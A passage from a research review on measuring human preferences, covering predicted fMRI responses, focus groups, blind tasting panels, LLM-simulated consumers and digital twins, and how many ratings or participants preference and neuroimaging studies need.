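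2. A neural network combines these over stretches of 100 seconds.
3. For each second, the network predicts the fMRI signal at 20,484 points on the cortex. The researchers also built predictions for 8,802 small volumes in eight deep structures, including the nucleus accumbens.

The model was trained on about 450 hours of scans from 25 people and tested on 695 others. On the test data with the clearest signal, its predictions correlated at nearly 0.4 with the group's average response. That was about twice the correlation for a typical member of the group, whose single scan is very noisy. Accuracy in deep brain structures was a third to a half of that in the cortex.

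*Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (2026), an outside check of TRIBE v2, found that the model predicted the right direction for seven of nine differences that an earlier fMRI study had found in the cortex. The result is only tentatively positive, because guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time.

Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) presents the system as a tool for neuroscience and medicine, and the licence forbids commercial use. Marketers might still want a version that predicts which videos will succeed. But such a version would compute its output entirely from the video, as gaze predictors do, so it can only help by presenting the video's information in a more useful form.

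Rodrigues (2026), in *Predicted Cortex Is Not a Domain-General Prior*, tested whether TRIBE v2's predicted brain responses forecast how well people would remember short videos better than the visual features that TRIBE v2 takes as input. On 499 clips from one collection, the visual features did better, with a correlation of 0.59 against 0.54. On 820 clips from another, the brain predictions did better, at 0.42 against 0.37. Rodrigues had planned to show that the brain predictions would do better on the first collection, and he reports that they did not. Converting the visual features into predicted brain activity sometimes helps a little, but nobody could have known in advance which collection it would help with.

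### The test on 48 YouTube videos

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay heatmaps*, tested whether predicted brain activity forecasts what people rewatch. They describe TRIBE as the winner of a 2025 competition, which the first version won. But they name TRIBE v2's files, so they appear to have tested the newer version.

Sahu and Pandey took the first minute of 48 videos and predicted how strongly the cortex overall would respond to each second. They compared this with YouTube's "most replayed" graph, which shows the moments that viewers return to. Viewers often replay openings, and the predicted response tends to fade during a clip, so the two could match for reasons unrelated to content. To prevent this, they removed the smooth trend over time from both before comparing them.

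The average correlation was 0.06, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.15. The loudness of the video predicted about as well, with a correlation of 0.04. Using particular parts of the cortex, including the medial prefrontal cortex, did not help. The replay graphs were reliable enough for a perfect predictor to reach about 0.9, so their unreliability does not explain the low correlation.

In one version of the analysis, Sahu and Pandey trained a model to predict replays from the whole pattern of cortical activity, but it learned the shape that replay graphs tend to share. Its predictions for videos it had not seen had a correlation of 0.47 with the actual replays. Using the average replay curve of the other videos as the prediction, with no brain data, gave the same correlation. With a stricter correction for time, the model's predictions fitted other videos as well as they fitted the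 right one.

The result is good evidence against using TRIBE v2's overall cortical response to find the moments that people will replay. It probably rules out a correlation above about 0.14. It is much weaker evidence against neuroforecasting in general, because the test covered only the cortex, not the nucleus accumbens, and compared moments within a video, while Genevsky and colleagues compared whole projects and videos. Sahu and Pandey also checked whether the predictions tracked view counts and found no relationship, but all 48 videos were already popular, so the sample had no unpopular videos to compare them with.

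Real scans might still succeed where predicted ones fail. TRIBE v2 predicts the average person's response, and averaging may remove whatever forecasts behaviour. Sahu and Pandey tried to avoid this problem by modelling four people separately, but the agreement among the four people's predicted responses also failed to track replays.

A more direct test would be to predict how the nucleus accumbens responds to the 32 videos that Genevsky and colleagues used, then compare the predictions with their real recordings. If the predictions don't resemble the recordings, there would be little reason to expect the predictions to forecast what people watch.

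## What do focus groups and tasting panels measure, and can simulated consumers replace them?

Companies were learning from small groups of customers long before researchers began scanning customers' brains. They ask people to discuss a product in a focus group or taste it on a tasting panel. Many companies now also use language models to simulate customers, which is much cheaper.

### How a focus group runs

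The sociologist Robert Merton ran some of the first focus groups during the Second World War, to study the morale of American soldiers. Market researchers adopted the method in the 1950s. *Focus Groups* (Krueger and Casey, 2014) describes the usual form. The researcher invites five to eight people who have something relevant in common, such as having recently bought sunscreen. A moderator asks open-ended questions, starting with general ones, and doesn't press the group to agree. The researcher runs at least three such groups and compares them.

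Focus groups reveal people's reasons and objections, and the words they use. Soft drink companies learned from focus groups that people often have a drink to be sociable, not because they are thirsty. A questionnaire that offered only answers about thirst and flavour would have missed this. Researchers therefore often run focus groups first, then write a survey based on what they hear.

Focus groups can't show how common a view is, because the researcher picks participants for what they have in common and they hear one another's answers. Suppose 6 of the 24 people in three groups dislike a sunscreen's smell. Even if all 24 had been a random sample of customers and had answered alone, the share of all customers who dislike it could be anywhere from 12% to 45%.

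### Who influences whom

Ana told six strangers that song B was "better made" just after the person before her had praised it. *Rethinking Focus Groups* (2025) lists conformity and dominant speakers among the frequent problems with focus groups. In *Evaluation of a collaboratively designed digital rehabilitation plan*, participants changed their positions as they talked, even though the researchers had kept the groups small and the moderator had drawn everyone in. People may change position because they heard a good argument or because they don't want to be the only one who disagrees, and a transcript rarely shows which. A simple precaution is to have everyone write down a ranking before anyone speaks.

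FHI 360's *Learning about focus groups from an RCT* describes a randomised experiment in which Greg Guest and colleagues compared focus groups with individual interviews. They assigned 310 African American men to 40 focus groups of about eight and another 40 men to individual interviews, with the same interviewer and the same 13 questions. When asked to name common health problems in their community, the groups named 32 different problems and the individuals named 31.

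The groups did produce more personal disclosures than the interviews, but they also contained nearly eight times as many men. Mental illness, for example, came up 15 times in the groups and six times in the interviews, a difference FHI 360 takes as a strength of focus groups. If each man had been as willing to mention it in a group as in an interview, it would have come up in about 29 of the 40 groups. The numbers are small, but the average man seems to have disclosed less in a group.

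There is little good evidence on how well focus groups predict sales. The best-known case is New Coke. In 1982, Coca-Cola asked 2,000 people about a change of recipe, and the results suggested that 10–12% of Coke drinkers would be unhappy, but that half of those would come to accept it. The Branding Journal's *New Coke* reports that loyal drinkers in focus groups were strongly opposed, but the researchers dismissed them as a minority. The company launched the new recipe in 1985 and, after an outcry, brought back the old one within three months. The opponents probably were a minority, but the focus groups may have shown how strongly they felt and how readily they would say so to others, which the survey missed. However, people remember this case because the launch failed, so it doesn't show how often focus groups are right. To find that out, researchers would have to record focus groups' verdicts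 on many products before launch and compare them with sales.

### From remarks to a preference model

To make a transcript useful to a preference model, a researcher turns it into attributes by listing every reason people gave, merging similar ones and coding each remark for the reasons it contains. The attributes can then serve as features in the model or as hypotheses to test on a larger sample.

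*Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (Pandey and Jajoo, 2026) did this with written survey remarks. Ninety-four women in India read descriptions of three sunscreens, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy each one, and explained why. Language models that did not see the ratings coded each explanation for seven reasons, including price, trust in the evidence and feel on the skin. Each reason was coded +1 if it favoured buying, −1 if it was an objection and 0 if it was absent.

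A statistical model given only each woman's background and the product predicted ratings by women outside its training data with an average error of 0.86 points. Adding the coded reasons reduced the error to 0.63. Some of this gain may be circular, since the women gave their reasons after their ratings, and people readily invent reasons for choices they never made. The reasons are also unavailable for customers who haven't yet given any. They are more useful for suggesting what to change. If price is the main objection to a sunscreen, the company can test a cheaper version.

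Participants' remarks can also be used directly as training data. For example, "I'd take the second one, it's less greasy" gives a pairwise comparison and a reason for it. But if eight people agree after one persuasive speech, their answers are not eight independent comparisons. To avoid data leakage, a developer should also put all the remarks from a discussion in either the training set or the test set.

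### Two kinds of tasting panel

Tasting panels either describe a product or rate how much they like it. A descriptive panel usually has about a dozen trained members, who practise with reference samples until they all mean the same thing by a word such as "astringent", then score how strong each attribute is. They aren't asked whether they like the food, because their training has made them unlike ordinary customers. Researchers ask untrained consumers that instead, and need far more of them because their tastes differ. Combining the two sets of scores shows which attributes go with liking.

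van den Bedem, Kuhl and Cotto (2026), in *Open-source benchmarking of plant-based and animal meats*, used only untrained consumers. In restaurants in San Francisco and New York, 2,684 people who eat meat tried products from 14 categories, such as burgers, bacon and nuggets. There were 121 plant-based products and one popular meat product per category. The study collected over 11,000 evaluations of the plant-based products, about four per person, and roughly 100 people tasted each product.

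The tasters did not know which product they were eating, since a brand name or the word "vegan" can affect how much people enjoy food. They ate one product at a time, in random order. Order matters because hungry people may rate the first product higher, and a salty sausage can make the next one seem bland. In a small study, chance can still make some orders more common than others. In the sunscreen test, 43 of the 94 women saw the expensive Korean product last and only 21 saw the cheap Ayurvedic one last. Rotation avoids this by using every order equally often.

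The tasters rated each product from 1 (dislike very much) to 7 (like very much). Unlike pairwise comparisons, such ratings can show that people dislike every product. Some people tend to give higher scores than others, so the researchers also compared each person's rating of a plant-based product with their rating of the meat.

| | Average liking, out of 7 |
| --- | --- |
| Meat product | 5.7 |
| Best plant-based product in each category | 5.0 |
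| All plant-based products | 4.3 |

The gap between the meat and the best plant-based product ranged from 2.0 points for bacon to 0.1 for unbreaded chicken fillets. For the fillets, 40% of tasters preferred the chicken, 32% preferred the plant-based version and 28% rated them equally. (Elsewhere, the paper puts the share who liked the plant-based fillet at least as much at 48%, although these figures add up to 60%.)

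The smallest gaps are probably too small, because which product comes top depends partly on luck. If ten equally good products each had 100 ratings, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest scorer would look about 0.23 points better than it was. Retesting the winners on new people would remove this bias.

Tasters also ticked words that applied to each product, such as "juicy" or "dry". Penalty analysis compares average liking between people who ticked a word and people who didn't. By this measure, plant-based products would gain most from being more savoury, juicy and tender and having a better aftertaste. But people who enjoy a burger may call it juicy because they enjoy it. Trained panelists could check this by scoring juiciness separately from liking.

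Categories where plant-based products tasted closer to meat also had larger market shares. Plant-based burgers and mince had about 14% of sales in their category, while plant-based bacon and hot dogs had less than 1%. The sales figures are for 2024 and the tasting began that November, so the results don't show that taste scores can forecast sales. Companies may have put more effort into improving burgers because burgers already sold well. One funder, Food System Innovations, runs the project where Cotto works, which aims to improve alternatives to meat. The data are public, however, so anyone can check the results.

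### Turning a written opinion into a rating

*RealCompanion* (2026) describes panels of simulated consumers as routine in commercial research. Researchers usually prompt a language model to answer as, say, a 45-year-old woman on a tight budget, then show it a product and ask how likely she is to buy it. If the model must answer with a number from 1 to 5, its answer is nearly always 3, while real people mostly pick 4 or 5.

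Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, ask for words instead. Their method, semantic similarity rating, has four steps:

1. The language model writes a short opinion in the voice of the consumer.
2. A second model converts the opinion into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same for five anchor statements, which run from being very unlikely to buy the product to being very likely.
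3. A program measures how similar the opinion is to each anchor.
4. It subtracts the lowest similarity from all five, then divides each result by their total. This gives a probability for each rating.

With made-up similarities, the calculation looks like this:

| Rating | Similarity to anchor | Minus the lowest | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 8% |
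| 3 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 21% |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 38% |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 33% |

The average rating is 3.96. Maier and colleagues repeat the calculation with six sets of anchors and average the probabilities, then average over all the simulated consumers.

The test of the method used 57 surveys about ideas for personal care products, with 9,300 responses from people in the United States. Simulated consumers using GPT-4o scored 0.88 for how closely their spread of ratings matched people's, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.26 when the model gave numbers directly.

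### What "90% of test–retest reliability" means

The simulated consumers' average ratings of the 57 products correlated at 0.72 with people's. People's averages also contain noise, so Maier and colleagues estimated how well two groups of people would agree. They split each survey's participants into random halves 2,000 times and correlated the halves' average ratings, which gave about 0.80. Dividing 0.72 by 0.80 gives the 90%.

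The 90% figure compares product averages from different people, none of whom took a survey twice. It therefore doesn't mean that the simulated consumers gave the right rating 90% of the time, or that any of them resembled a particular person. They also have more room for improvement than the remaining 10% suggests. Noise in both halves of a survey lowers the correlation between them to 0.80, but a model that knew the true averages would add no noise of its own. It would correlate with either half at the square root of 0.80, or about 0.89. The simulated consumers' correlation of 0.72 is 81% of that noise ceiling.

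A correlation of 0.72 is still impressive, because most of the products had average scores within a few tenths of a point of 4.0, which made them hard to rank. But Maier and colleagues had adjusted the anchors by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the method may do worse on others. They also credit the method's success partly to the many online discussions of such products in the language models' training data. The surveys measured stated intentions to buy rather than actual purchases. All nine researchers worked for Colgate-Palmolive or for PyMC Labs, the consultancy that developed the method with the company, and the paper lists no outside funding.

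In a side experiment, they left out the simulated consumers' age, income and other details. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then matched the spread of real ratings better (0.91 against 0.82), but its score for ranking the products fell from 92% to 50%. It gave nearly everything a 4 or a 5, as people do, but didn't distinguish good products from bad ones.

### Digital twins of real people

A digital twin is a simulated consumer that represents one real person. In an earlier study, researchers interviewed over 1,000 people for two hours each and used the interviews to build their twins. They reported that the twins predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people's own earlier answers did.

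Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They created a digital twin of each participant by giving GPT-4.1 that person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, finances, reasoning and other subjects. The twins and the 1,784 people then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job.

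Accuracy in the table is 1 minus the average error divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.83. The correlation shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also gave higher answers than other twins.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
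| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The twins' accuracy of 75% is only 12 percentage points above the 63% that random answers score. The extra questions made the model barely more accurate than it was with demographic facts alone, though they did help it tell people apart. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation from any set-up was 0.23.

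The interview-based twins had much higher correlations partly because that study compared each person's answers with the twin's across many questions. A twin of Ben that gave only the most common answer to each question could do well on that test. Peng and colleagues compared different people's answers to the same question, which is what matters for predicting who will buy something.

### Matching averages and matching people

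Suppose four people rate a song 2, 3, 5 and 6 out of 10, and three simulated panels try to reproduce their ratings:

| Panel | Ratings | Average | Average error per person | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real people | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 4 | | |
| Same rating for everyone | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 1.5 | None, as the ratings don't vary |
| Right ratings, wrong people | 5, 2, 6, 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
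| Right order, too generous | 4, 5, 7, 8 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

The panel that gives everyone the same rating has the smallest error, although it contains no information about who likes the song. The next panel matches both the average and the spread exactly, but it also contains no information about individuals. Only the last panel shows who likes the song more, though its average is badly wrong. Either of the first two would do for a sales forecast, but only the last would help a service choose songs for Ana.

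Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini profiles of 14,000 people from 28 European countries and asked for answers to 15 questions about attitudes. The models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical answer of people with the same profile, but only at 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answer.

The maximum correlation for these last figures is about 0.44 rather than 1, because the profiles explained only 19% of the variation in people's answers. The rest comes from things the profiles leave out, including chance. Neither model is among the strongest now available, but a stronger one would have the same limit unless it were given more information about each person.

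The simulated answers were also too predictable. The profile accounted for 19% of the variation in people's answers. In the simulated answers, the variation due to the profile equalled 62% of that same human total with Gemini and 47% with GPT-5-mini, so both models exaggerated how much a person's profile determines their opinions. Running the same profile again didn't restore the missing variety, because the variation between runs was only 12% of the variation that the profile leaves unexplained in people.

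### What a simulated panel can replace

A simulated panel can get the overall average right but the averages for some groups of customers wrong. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, cite a study of American voters in which simulated and real answers correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 overall, but at about 0.02 for political independents in 2020. They distinguish two errors a panel can make. It may contain too many young city dwellers, which a company can correct by giving their answers less weight. It may also overstate how much young city dwellers want the product, which reweighting can't fix. To detect the second error, the company needs real people's answers to the same question.

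Simulated reasons are also a poor substitute for the ones people give in a focus group. When Pandey and Jajoo had a language model guess the women's reasons, it often repeated the selling points in the product description, even for women who had rejected them. On 30 difficult cases, their statistical model was wrong by 1.28 points when it used the women's own reasons, 1.76 with no reasons and 2.28 with the simulated ones.

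Simulated discussions are also too uniform. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) had AI agents continue real Reddit discussions. On a measure of how similar the comments were in meaning, ordinary agents scored 0.54, agents with realistic personas 0.46 and the original human commenters 0.23. A simulated focus group is therefore likely to miss objections that nobody at the company had thought of, and hearing those objections is a good reason to run a focus group.

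AI agents may be more useful as members of a human group. Chakraborty and colleagues added them to online discussions among 221 students. The share of students who got no reply fell from 63% to between 21% and 27%, and the students' own comments became more varied.

The strongest case for simulated consumers is early screening, when a company has too many ideas to test on people. *TwinStore* (2026) simulates shoppers in a virtual shop to narrow down the options before a test with real customers. Screening works best for familiar products that people can judge from a description. A language model cannot taste a new plant-based sausage, but it might predict what people who taste it will think, and TasteBench for food compares models with panelists on that kind of task. If a simulated panel cuts 50 toothpaste ideas to ten, the company should still test a few of the rejected ones on people to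 find out whether any were good.

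## How much data is needed, and how good must it be?

A single total, such as 3,669 ratings, says little about whether a preference dataset is large enough. That depends on how the ratings divide among people and items. Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, built an AI system that estimates from photographs how safe a street feels, so that a map can suggest reassuring walking routes. To check its estimates, they asked people to rate photographs of streets in Huddersfield, in northern England, from 1 (least safe) to 5. Their study has four sizes:

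| Number | In the street study | Question it limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 70 sessions, roughly one per person | Would other people agree? |
| Items | 494 photographs | Would the result hold for other streets? |
| Judgements per item | 7.4 on average | What do people on average think of this street? |
| Judgements per person | 52 on average | What does this person think of streets in general? |

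Multiplying the first number by the fourth gives the same total as multiplying the second by the third. If that total is fixed, a researcher can increase one number only by reducing the number it is multiplied by. Feeling safe isn't quite the same as having a preference, but the same arithmetic applies to preferences for songs or foods.

### Ratings per item and the noise ceiling

Two people who rated the same photograph differed by 1.17 points on average. Parkinson and colleagues estimated the reliability of a single rating at 0.138, so only about 14% of the variation in single ratings came from agreed-upon differences between streets. The rest came from individual opinion, mood and chance.

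Averaging several people's ratings keeps the shared part and cancels out much of the rest. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability *R* of an average of *k* ratings, where ρ is the reliability of one:

R = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With 7.4 ratings per photograph, *R* is 1.02 / 1.88 = 0.54. The noise ceiling is the square root of *R*, about 0.74. Even a perfect model of public opinion would therefore correlate at only 0.74 with the averages in this study. (The paper also gives the reliability as 0.525, which would put the ceiling at 0.72.)

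Turning the formula round gives the number of ratings needed to reach a chosen reliability:

k = R(1 − ρ) / (ρ(1 − R))

A ceiling of 0.9 requires a reliability of 0.81, and so 27 ratings per photograph.

| Ratings per photograph | Noise ceiling |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.87 |
| 27 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.97 |

Going from 5 ratings to 10 raises the ceiling by 0.12, while going from 50 to 100 raises it by only 0.03.

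The estimate of 27 ratings may be too high. Parkinson and colleagues showed 16 of the photographs to everyone, so those got about 64 ratings each, while the other 478 got between five and six. This raised the average to 7.4, which is more than most photographs received. If 5.5 is fairer for a typical photograph, the reliability of a single rating is about 0.18, and 20 ratings would be enough.

A question needs fewer ratings when people agree more on the answer. In *SCRIBE* (Kolling, Moussa and colleagues, 2026), 921 people rated how strongly properties such as pleasantness apply to words. A single rating had a reliability of 0.40 when the word stood alone, but 0.24 when the word came in a sentence designed to strengthen the property. By the same formula, a ceiling of 0.9 would take 7 ratings for a word alone and 14 for a word in such a sentence.

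A noise ceiling also helps to show why a model scores badly. The street system's predictions correlated with people's average ratings at 0.26, about 35% of the ceiling of 0.74. Parkinson and colleagues then tried a version that had scored 44% higher on their benchmark, but it did no better on the Huddersfield photographs (0.25). They suggest that some shared constraint held both versions back. Noise in the ratings can't be the main constraint, because both correlations were far below the ceiling. A more likely cause is that both versions learned from the same 49 photographs, taken elsewhere. More ratings of the test photographs would measure the models' performance more precisely but wouldn't improve it.

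### More items or more ratings per item?

Suppose a company can afford 3,600 ratings to test a model whose correlation with the public's true average opinion is 0.5. If a single rating is as unreliable as in the street study, the company has these options:

| Design | Noise ceiling | Correlation it would observe | Margin of error after correcting for noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,600 items, 1 rating each | 0.37 | 0.19 | ±0.08 |
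| 360 items, 10 ratings each | 0.78 | 0.39 | ±0.11 |
| 133 items, 27 ratings each | 0.90 | 0.45 | ±0.15 |

The design with the lowest uncorrected correlation gives the most precise answer, because every extra item is a new test of the model. But correcting the correlation means dividing it by the noise ceiling, which the company can't estimate unless some items have two or more ratings. A sensible compromise is to collect one rating for most items and several for a random subset. The calculation also assumes that new items cost nothing, which is true of street photographs but not of food products such as sausages.

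*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which tested ways of predicting how a panel of annotators would label emotions, also found that spreading labels across items saved money compared with concentrating them on fewer items. This held under all 15 budgets tested, and the saving was statistically significant in 14. Extra labels on the same item still helped, but each helped less than the one before. In one collection of emotional speech, the first extra label reduced the prediction error by 0.58 units and the next by 0.22.

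The answer can change when the aim is to decide which of two models is closer to human judgement. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulated data to compare designs. More items were the better use of money when the measure was the number of items on which each model won, but more ratings per item were better when it was the average size of each model's errors. With 1,000 items, a statistically significant difference in average error required at least 25 raters per item. Few test sets have close to 25,000 ratings, so some published claims that one model matches people better than another are probably less reliable than they look.

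Comparing every pair takes many judgements, since just fifty paintings make 1,225 pairs. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) describes a project that asked experts about only 612 of them, or about 24 comparisons per painting. In a check using judgements from an AI model, a ranking from 612 pairs correlated at 0.986 with the ranking from all 1,225. But the model may be more consistent than people. Some agreement was also inevitable because the smaller set was part of the larger one. The check shows that comparing every pair is wasteful, but not that 612 human judgements would give the right order.

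### Learning one person's taste from scratch

More raters give a better estimate of the public's taste, but the researcher has to ask Ana more questions to reduce the noise in her own ratings.

*Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (Bethi, Jhade and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a neural network can predict five people's ratings of paintings for beauty and for how much they liked them. About half of the 477 paintings were abstract, and the rest showed recognisable scenes. For each kind, a network learned from about 140 paintings and predicted the ratings of 99 others. The table shows the correlation between its predictions and the real ratings.

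| | Average of all five raters | One rater, from that person's own ratings | One rater, from the other four people's ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beauty, abstract | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Liking, abstract | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Beauty, recognisable scenes | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Liking, recognisable scenes | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

When people judged the beauty of recognisable scenes, the average opinion of four other people predicted a rater's opinion better than 140 of that rater's own answers did. Averaging reduces noise, and people agree more about such pictures than about abstract ones.

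Bethi and colleagues conclude that personal models would probably need orders of magnitude more data per person. That may be right, but nobody in the dataset rated the same painting twice, so we don't know each rater's noise ceiling. If a rater's answers had a reliability of 0.5, the ceiling would be 0.71, and a model scoring 0.3 could still improve a lot. With a reliability of 0.2, the ceiling would be 0.45, and even thousands more examples could improve the score only modestly. Asking each rater to repeat 30 paintings would help tell these cases apart.

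Comparisons may be a faster way to collect the extra data. In a small trial with five usable participants, choosing between two paintings took 10.7 seconds on average, while rating one took 27.3. But a comparison gives less information than a rating. Bethi and colleagues converted the ratings into pairs, and a model trained on the pairs did somewhat worse than one trained on the ratings. It stopped improving at about 7 to 10 comparisons per painting.

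### Learning it with other people's help

*FSPO* (2025) gives an upper limit on what a few comparisons can reveal. Each answer has two possible values, so *N* answers can distinguish at most 2<sup>N</sup> kinds of person, which is 32,768 for fifteen answers. If noise makes each answer match the person's real preference only 80% of the time, an answer carries at most 0.28 bits of information instead of 1, and fifteen answers can reliably separate only about 18 kinds.

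That is far too few to describe someone's taste in full, but it can be enough to place a person among types that a model has already learned. Methods that draw on other users' data, such as collaborative filtering, depend on this. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) combines shared reward functions with personal weights, as LoRe does, but also selects which pairs of answers to ask each user about. It picks the pair whose predicted result depends most on what is still uncertain about the user's weights. With 15 such questions, the method did as well as with more than 40 random ones, and it needed about one twenty-fifth of the data required to train a separate model for each person.

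In a test of the method, 28 volunteers each answered 15 comparisons, and the system then adapted GPT-4o's answers to each person's taste. In 15 further comparisons, the volunteers chose the adapted answer over the ordinary one 67% of the time, with a margin of error of 10 percentage points either way. This is encouraging for so little data, but the adapted answers might have been better for everyone. Showing some volunteers answers adapted to somebody else would have tested this.

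*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) reports adapting a reward model to an unknown user with a few dozen ranked pairs. *PerSPL* (2026) tries to get more from a small set of comparisons by adding chatbot answers that nobody has judged. The model predicts which of these answers each user would prefer, then trains on those predictions. This adds no new facts about the user, so it can help only if the first predictions are mostly right.

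These methods have done less well on real data. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) compared several of them on PRISM, using data from 1,287 people with about six conversations each. A single shared model predicted 64.4% of choices correctly. LoRe predicted 63.0%, and no earlier personal method beat the shared model overall. A new method, which learns starting weights that adapt well after a few examples, reached 65.3%. On judgements of Reddit summaries, with 100 training pairs from each person, the shared model scored 67.8% and the new method 69.6%.

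The difference is probably due to the users. For the volunteer test, Shenfeld and colleagues learned their reward functions from 84 simulated people, each with two clear traits, such as liking short answers. Real tastes are messier, and most people agree about many pairs, so a personal model can improve only on the pairs where someone differs from the majority. Fifteen comparisons may therefore capture a strong liking for brevity but leave most of a person's taste unexplained.

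A person's past reviews can sometimes stand in for comparisons, as the profile-based ranker in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* showed.

### When more data helps a reward model

For a shared reward model, the number of people and pairs can run into millions. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, collected 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users vote on answers. They treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one, and trained models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The effect of adding data depended on what they tested:

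| Test | Effect of more training pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Spotting answers with planted errors or irrelevant content | Steady improvement at every model size |
| Picking the correct answer in maths, coding and similar subjects | Steady improvement in the largest model, patchy in the middle one, none in the smallest |
| Predicting which answer people or an AI judge preferred | No steady improvement at any size |

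Wang and colleagues think style explains much of the last result. Early in training, the models relied on length. They were right 82% of the time when voters preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when voters preferred the shorter one. Further training raised the second figure without lowering the first. Many judges in the preference tests liked long, heavily formatted answers, so a model that had learned to rely less on length scored no better on those tests. After a correction for style, the largest model mostly beat the middle one, but adding training pairs still didn't help.

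Another possible reason is that votes on a technical forum reflect what its users value, so even fifteen million of them may not show what chatbot users want. Facts are the same for both groups, which is why scores on the objective tests could keep improving.

The forum data were still useful as preparation, and a large supply of such roughly relevant data helps most when direct evidence is scarce. Wang and colleagues trained the models further on sets of human preferences, both with and without training them on the forum votes first. With about 7,000 human comparisons, training on the votes first raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy on real users' preferences from 64.8% to 66.7%. With 800,000 comparisons, it raised accuracy from 68.1% to 68.9%.

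### When better labels beat more labels

The source of the data matters even when the amount stays the same. Wang and colleagues trained three models, each on 800,000 pairs from a different website. The Stack Exchange model predicted 62.8% of people's preferences on one test, compared with 60.2% for Quora and 55.1% for Reddit.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied data quality within a collection. They gathered public preference pairs and checked them in two stages. First, people labelled a small set under strict rules, and language models used those labels as examples to label similar pairs. Then software checked millions more pairs, keeping those that agreed with reward models trained in the first stage and sending doubtful ones to the language models.

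Adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs did not improve the initial model, but adding checked pairs kept improving it. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 pairs, 1.8% of an early version of the collection, beat the best previous open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

Human checking mattered most. Filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human checking raised it by 2.3. A separate experiment showed that the way people checked made a large difference:

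| What the annotators had | Gain in average score |
| --- | --- |
| The conversation and both answers | 0.4 |
| Also notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and other tools | 3.2 |

Much of this gain probably reflects better judgements of correctness, because search engines help annotators notice false answers. A search engine can't help them decide whether Ana should prefer a warm answer to a brief one. For questions of taste, researchers may instead improve the data by repeating questions, recording who answered, and distinguishing one person's change of mind from disagreement between people.

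Automatic filtering could make a model of taste worse. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that an independent reward model often disagreed with the recorded labels in popular preference datasets. Some of those labels must be mistakes, but others may record unusual tastes, and discarding both would make people's preferences look more consistent than they are. Wu's label-corruption experiment also showed that good accuracy does not prove that labels are clean.

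### How many brains?

A study that compares people needs far more participants than one that compares songs. If a researcher wants to know whether people whose nucleus accumbens responds strongly to music also enjoy music more in daily life, each person supplies one data point, however long the scan lasts. If the researcher instead wants to know which of 36 songs excites a group most, each song is a data point, and every person scanned helps to measure all 36.

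Differences between people are also usually small. *From big associations to big practices* (Wu and Chang, 2025) discusses correlations of 0.02 to 0.05 between personality and the brain. A study needs about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.05, and about 19,600 for a correlation of 0.02.

Small studies make such effects look larger than they are. When researchers test thousands of brain areas in a few dozen people, chance pushes some estimates far from zero, and those estimates get the attention. Noble, Shearer and colleagues corrected for this in *The Hidden Landscape of Missed Effects in Human Functional Neuroimaging* (2026), using 63 studies from seven datasets, with 52,979 people in all. They measured how the spread of estimates narrows as samples grow, and used this to estimate how wide it would be without sampling error. For psychological traits, more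 than 99% of the corrected effects were smaller than 0.2 standard deviations, a size researchers conventionally call small.

The table shows how many people a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting an effect. The middle column gives the number needed to reach that chance for half of all effects in single brain areas or connections, without correcting for multiple tests. The last column is for a single test that combines information from across the brain.

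| What the study compares | Single areas or connections | Whole-brain pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who differ psychologically | About 16,000 | Up to 100 |
| People who differ physically, such as in age | About 2,000 | Up to 25 |
| The same people in different mental states | About 700–1,500 | Up to 25 |

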